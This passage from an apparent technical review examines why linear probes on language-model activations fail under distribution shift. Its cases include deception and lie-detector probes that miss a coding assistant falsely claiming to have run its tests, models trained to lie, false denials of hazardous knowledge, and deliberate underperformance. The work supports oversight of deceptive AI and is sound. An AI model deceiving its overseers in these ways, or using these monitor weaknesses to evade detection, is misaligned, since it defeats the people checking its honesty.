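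Only this last result provides much information about the activations. It makes a strong signal unlikely for this probe, layer and task, but a weak one remains possible. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with about 600 families would have had only a 35% chance of detecting a two-point effect, and decided not to run it.

A probe that passes a positive control may still miss a subtler signal. To find the smallest signal the probe can detect, a researcher can add a known artificial shift to the activations of one class and reduce it until the probe fails. The two-class formula gives a rough estimate of the accuracy to expect. With 5,376 features and 3,480 balanced training examples, a signal of ‖μ‖ = 0.5 would allow an ideal classifier to reach 69% accuracy, but a difference-of-means probe would reach only about 57%. Distinguishing 57% from chance with 80% power takes about 360 independent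 test examples.

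## Telling overfitting from reliance on misleading cues

A probe that does well in training and badly in use may have one of three problems. It may have fitted noise, meaning accidents of its training examples. It may have learned a misleading cue, which accompanies the label in the training source but not elsewhere. Or it may be applied to a new kind of input, where the label shifts the activations in a different direction. Only the first is overfitting in the sense used here. More labels from the same source and a stronger penalty reduce it, but they usually do little to fix the other two.

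Suppose a company trains a probe for deceptive replies on 300 sales conversations. If the probe has fitted noise, it will do badly on the next 300 sales conversations. If most of the deceptive replies in the training set mention refunds, the probe may rely on that cue, doing well on the next 300 conversations but flagging honest replies about refunds on another company's site. Even a probe that doesn't rely on such a cue may miss the lies of a coding assistant that falsely claims to have run its tests.

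### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Fitting noise | Misleading cue | New kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score against grouped held-out score | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Held-out score against score on a new source | About equal | Large drop, sometimes to below chance | Large drop, usually towards chance |
| More data of the same kind | Both scores rise | New-source score stays low | New-source score stays low |
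| Stronger penalty | Held-out score rises | Can help or harm | Little change |
| Remedy | More labels, stronger penalty, fewer features | Examples that break the link between cue and label | Labelled examples of the new kind, or a separate probe |

Comparing training and held-out scores needs care when features outnumber examples, because the training score is then nearly always perfect. A probe that scores 100% in training and 97% on held-out groups needs no remedy. A held-out score of 75% is harder to interpret, since the label may be difficult to predict from that layer with any amount of data. If the learning curve is still rising, or a stronger penalty raises the held-out score, fitting noise is at least part of the problem.

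For the second comparison, the new source should differ in how its examples were made, not just in subject. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject and got a perfect AUROC on two others. But every subject used the same template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lie, as the paper acknowledges.

An AUROC far below 0.5 on a new source suggests that the probe relies on a misleading cue. A probe that has only fitted noise should have an AUROC close to 0.5, because that noise is unrelated to the new labels. An AUROC of 0.15, for example, means that the probe ranks most pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, usually because something it relies on now accompanies the opposite label.

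If the score falls only towards chance, either a misleading cue or a new kind of input could be the cause. One test is to write a few dozen examples in the style of the original source that break the suspected link between cue and label, such as honest replies that mention refunds. If the probe fails on these, it relies on the cue. Another test is to train one probe on both sources. If it does about as well on each source as a probe trained on that source alone, one linear probe can serve both, and the original training set didn't contain enough information to find it.

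### A word that accompanies the label

Suppose a dataset has equally many positive and negative examples, and the word "refund" appears in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. One coordinate of the activation, c, is +1 if the word is present and −1 otherwise. Another coordinate, x, carries the genuine signal. It is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, plus standard normal noise that is independent of the word.

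With unlimited training data, logistic regression arrives at

score = 2x + (ln 9)c ≈ 2x + 2.2c

These are the true log-odds in this source, so no probe can be more accurate there. The table compares this probe with others, on the same source and on a new one where half the examples in each class contain the word.

| Probe | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine signal only | 84% | 84% |
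| Word only | 90% | 50% |
| Logistic regression, unlimited data | 93% | 72% |
| Difference of means, original features | 93% | 77% |
| Difference of means, standardised features | 92% | 63% |

The probe that uses the word "refund" scores better in cross-validation, because the word is just as informative in every held-out fold as in the training folds. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of 2.2 more precise. The probe correctly classifies only 46% of positives without the word, but these are too rare in the original source to affect its score much.

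A stronger penalty doesn't reliably help either. As λ grows, the logistic probe's direction approaches the difference of means, which relies less on the word if the features keep their original scale and more if they are standardised. Accuracy on the new source therefore ends up at 77% with the original scale and 63% with standardised features, although the held-out score barely differs between the two.

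Someone who suspects that the probe relies on the word can check without a new source by computing the AUROC separately for texts with and without it. The logistic probe's AUROC is 0.98 overall but 0.92 within either set, because the word no longer helps. Nobody can run this check for every possible cue, so a new source is still useful.

### Language proficiency on new corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*) trained probes to grade language learners' texts from beginner (A1) to advanced (C). They used 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages, seven embedding models and five kinds of probe, three of them linear. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. This measure counts an error of two levels four times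 as heavily as an error of one.

The probes' agreement averaged 0.587 when the training and test texts came from the same corpora, and 0.379 when the test texts came from a corpus left out of training. Agreement for a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Overfitting to noise can't explain most of this drop, because the starting figure of 0.587 was already measured on held-out texts. It does seem to have hurt some of the probes, though. With about 4,800 training texts, linear regression averaged 0.46 to 0.53 on the three models with 4,096 features, and 0.59 to 0.63 on the four with fewer. An unpenalised regression would show this pattern as the number of features approaches the number of training texts. But agreement also fell on new corpora with far fewer features,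 from an average of 0.601 to 0.420 for one model with 1,024.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the drop to properties of each corpus, such as its topics, language and rating method. This is plausible because 96% of the texts in the Italian corpus are A2 or B1, while 76% of those in one of the English corpora are B2 or higher. A probe that recognised only the corpus could therefore guess many grades roughly right, but this would not help it on a corpus it had never seen.

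Leaving out a corpus changes all these properties at once, so the experiment can't show which matters most. The meaning of the grades may also change. In one Portuguese corpus, a learner's grade is based on the course they attended, while in an English one, grades are based on judges' rankings of pairs of essays. If a B1 in one corpus would be a B2 in another, even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match some of the human grades.

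### Medical answers in four writing styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed one property at a time. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They trained probes to recognise correct answers using the textbook versions of 400 questions, then tested the probes on the other 100. The table gives the average AUROC over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

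| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.775 |
| Patient style | 0.728 |
| Casual style | 0.696 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam dataset | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA, another exam dataset | 0.56 |

The losses on new styles are somewhat understated, because the layer for each style was chosen by its performance on the test questions. When the layer is chosen using only textbook questions, the average loss over the other three styles rises from 0.095 to 0.160. In a separate test, the loss from moving to unfamiliar medical specialties was only 0.03.

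The larger drop on MedMCQA seems to come from losing a cue. Rewriting 100 of its questions as MedQA-style case descriptions, with the answers unchanged, barely changed the AUROC (0.559 against 0.561). When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.727. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten data, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA.

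Mishra and colleagues argue that length can't explain the signal, since probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers still reached 0.653. They add that length doesn't affect their comparisons, because they built all the inputs the same way. The second argument doesn't hold for MedMCQA, because they didn't rewrite its answers for the main test. If 0.653 is the fairer starting point, the drop on MedMCQA is about 0.09 instead of 0.21, and there is no drop on MMLU-medical.

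### Did the penalty cause the gap on clinical notes?

On clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data, the difference of means beat logistic regression on all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUROC. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the ridge penalty tied the logistic probe too closely to textbook style, while the difference of means has no penalty.

The gap between the logistic and difference-of-means probes is probably more likely to come from a ridge penalty that is too weak than from one that is too strong. A stronger penalty makes a logistic probe more like the difference of means, so it should narrow the gap. The logistic probes had 2,304 to 4,096 features, 800 training examples and C = 1, which means a λ of only 0.00125. Their extreme probabilities also suggest large weights. For one question, a probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer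 0.003.

But logistic regression was slightly ahead on textbook questions, by 0.776 to 0.754, although the layer had been chosen to suit it. If noise were the only cause, the difference of means should have scored higher there too. Another possibility is that the logistic probe learned to cancel noise that is correlated in textbook prose but not in clinical notes, a problem that more textbook questions would not fix. In the earlier example with correlated noise, subtracting part of the second feature raised accuracy from 84% to 99%. If the correlation disappears in a new source, the same subtraction adds noise and accuracy drops to 77%, while the difference of means stays at 84%.

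Chance may also play a part. The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all were tested on the same 100 questions.

Mishra and colleagues did not vary the penalty, though doing so would be an easy way to test these explanations. If a stronger penalty closed the gap on clinical notes without lowering the score on textbook questions, the weak penalty was the cause. If it closed the gap but lowered the textbook score, or if the gap remained after training on several thousand textbook questions, the change in correlations would be the better explanation.

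Other studies do not show that the difference of means is generally better under distribution shift. Bajwa and Poesio found it less accurate than logistic regression on real high-stakes conversations when both averaged over tokens (0.737 against 0.774), but it came first on one of their two new deception datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested both methods on conversations where a model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. At the deeper of two layers, the difference of means scored 0.44 and logistic regression 0.84.

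### Truth probes and negation

The best-known early example of this kind of failure concerns probes for true statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that two existing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways, including from plain statements to negated ones.

A probe trained on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones because it relies on a simple cue. True affirmative statements link things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and false ones link things that don't. A probe that detects only whether the two things belong together would make no errors on these statements. But it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false, so its AUROC on negated statements would be close to 0. Training on more affirmative statements would not correct this, however many were added,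 but adding a modest number of negated ones could.

The outcome also depends on the language model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models' lack of a consistent representation of truth, not to the probes. However, beating chance only requires an AUROC above 0.5, and negation can still mislead probes. One of Mishra and colleagues' probes gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct answer that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent".

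### Deception probes in 2026

Adding negated statements to the training data removes one cue but may leave others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on Llama-3.3-70B, using examples where relying on a suspected cue would give the wrong label. In one test, the prompt posed a simple sum and required the answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer followed this instruction.

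All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements scored 0.105, and the probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, scored 0.032. Even if a large training set removes nearly all the noise from a probe's direction, the probe can still be almost always wrong when the cue reverses.

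Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the instruction test, which is unsurprising because they designed its training data to break that link. A separate test provides better evidence. The model played characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe was tested on separating true answers from false ones given under the same character prompt. The new probe scored 0.976 on this test, compared with 0.885 for the probe trained on affirmative and negated statements.

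Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific cues but only 0.171 on the character test.

Moustafa and colleagues found similar reversals after training probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. On a dataset in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on part of that dataset reached about 0.95, although it used activations from a follow-up question. The obedience cue might explain the reversal, since safety training encourages a model to deny such knowledge, but the study did not test this.

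Some failures look more like the result of new kinds of input. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but the performance of every activation-based detector dropped sharply on models that had been trained to lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Even a perfect probe for false statements would not flag these.

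### Paired examples and varied sources

The most direct way to reduce a probe's reliance on a known cue is to add training examples that break the cue's link with the label. Suppose the training set in the "refund" example has 1,000 texts. Adding 100 positives without the word and 100 negatives with it halves the word's weight and raises accuracy on the new source from 72% to about 81%. Removing the link completely takes 800 such texts instead of 200. A researcher who can't collect new texts could instead count each of the 100 texts in the original set that go against the link nine times. This also removes the link, but leaves the equivalent of only about 360 equally weighted examples.

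Pairing texts can remove many misleading cues at once, even cues nobody has identified. If every text has a positive and a negative version on the same topic, topic words are equally common in both classes. But pairing can't remove anything that consistently differs between the two versions. In von Klinski and colleagues' comparison, the probe trained on 129,776 paired responses still did worst on the instruction test.

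Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, which differ only in the system prompt, have the same limitation. Several probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, and four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new dataset that also varied only the system prompt. On role-play scenarios where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706. A similar probe had reached 0.964 on those scenarios with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the lower score may be partly due to the smaller model.

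When a language model writes the pairs, it can introduce cues such as longer correct answers. For a later test on real patients' questions, Mishra and colleagues required the two versions to share most of their wording and differ in length by at most two words. A word-counting classifier then scored 0.51.

Varied sources help if they break the link between the cue and the label or cover kinds of input that the probe would otherwise miss. Training on all four writing styles raised Mishra and colleagues' AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.061. But the four-style average was 0.729, almost the same as for patient-style text alone (0.728). Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing three types of lie was not the best choice on any of their four test sets.

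Adding sources can even create a misleading cue. If most positives come from one source and most negatives from another, the probe can learn to recognise the source. Each source should therefore have about the same share of positives, which was not the case for the language-proficiency corpora.

Changing the probe's input does not remove the need for better examples. SAE latents did not make probes more robust in the earlier comparison on shifted prompts, and Moustafa and colleagues found them no better than ordinary activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on role-play scenarios and searched for principal components that would also work on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. But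 the search required labels from the new data, and simpler ways of ranking the components did not identify the right ones.
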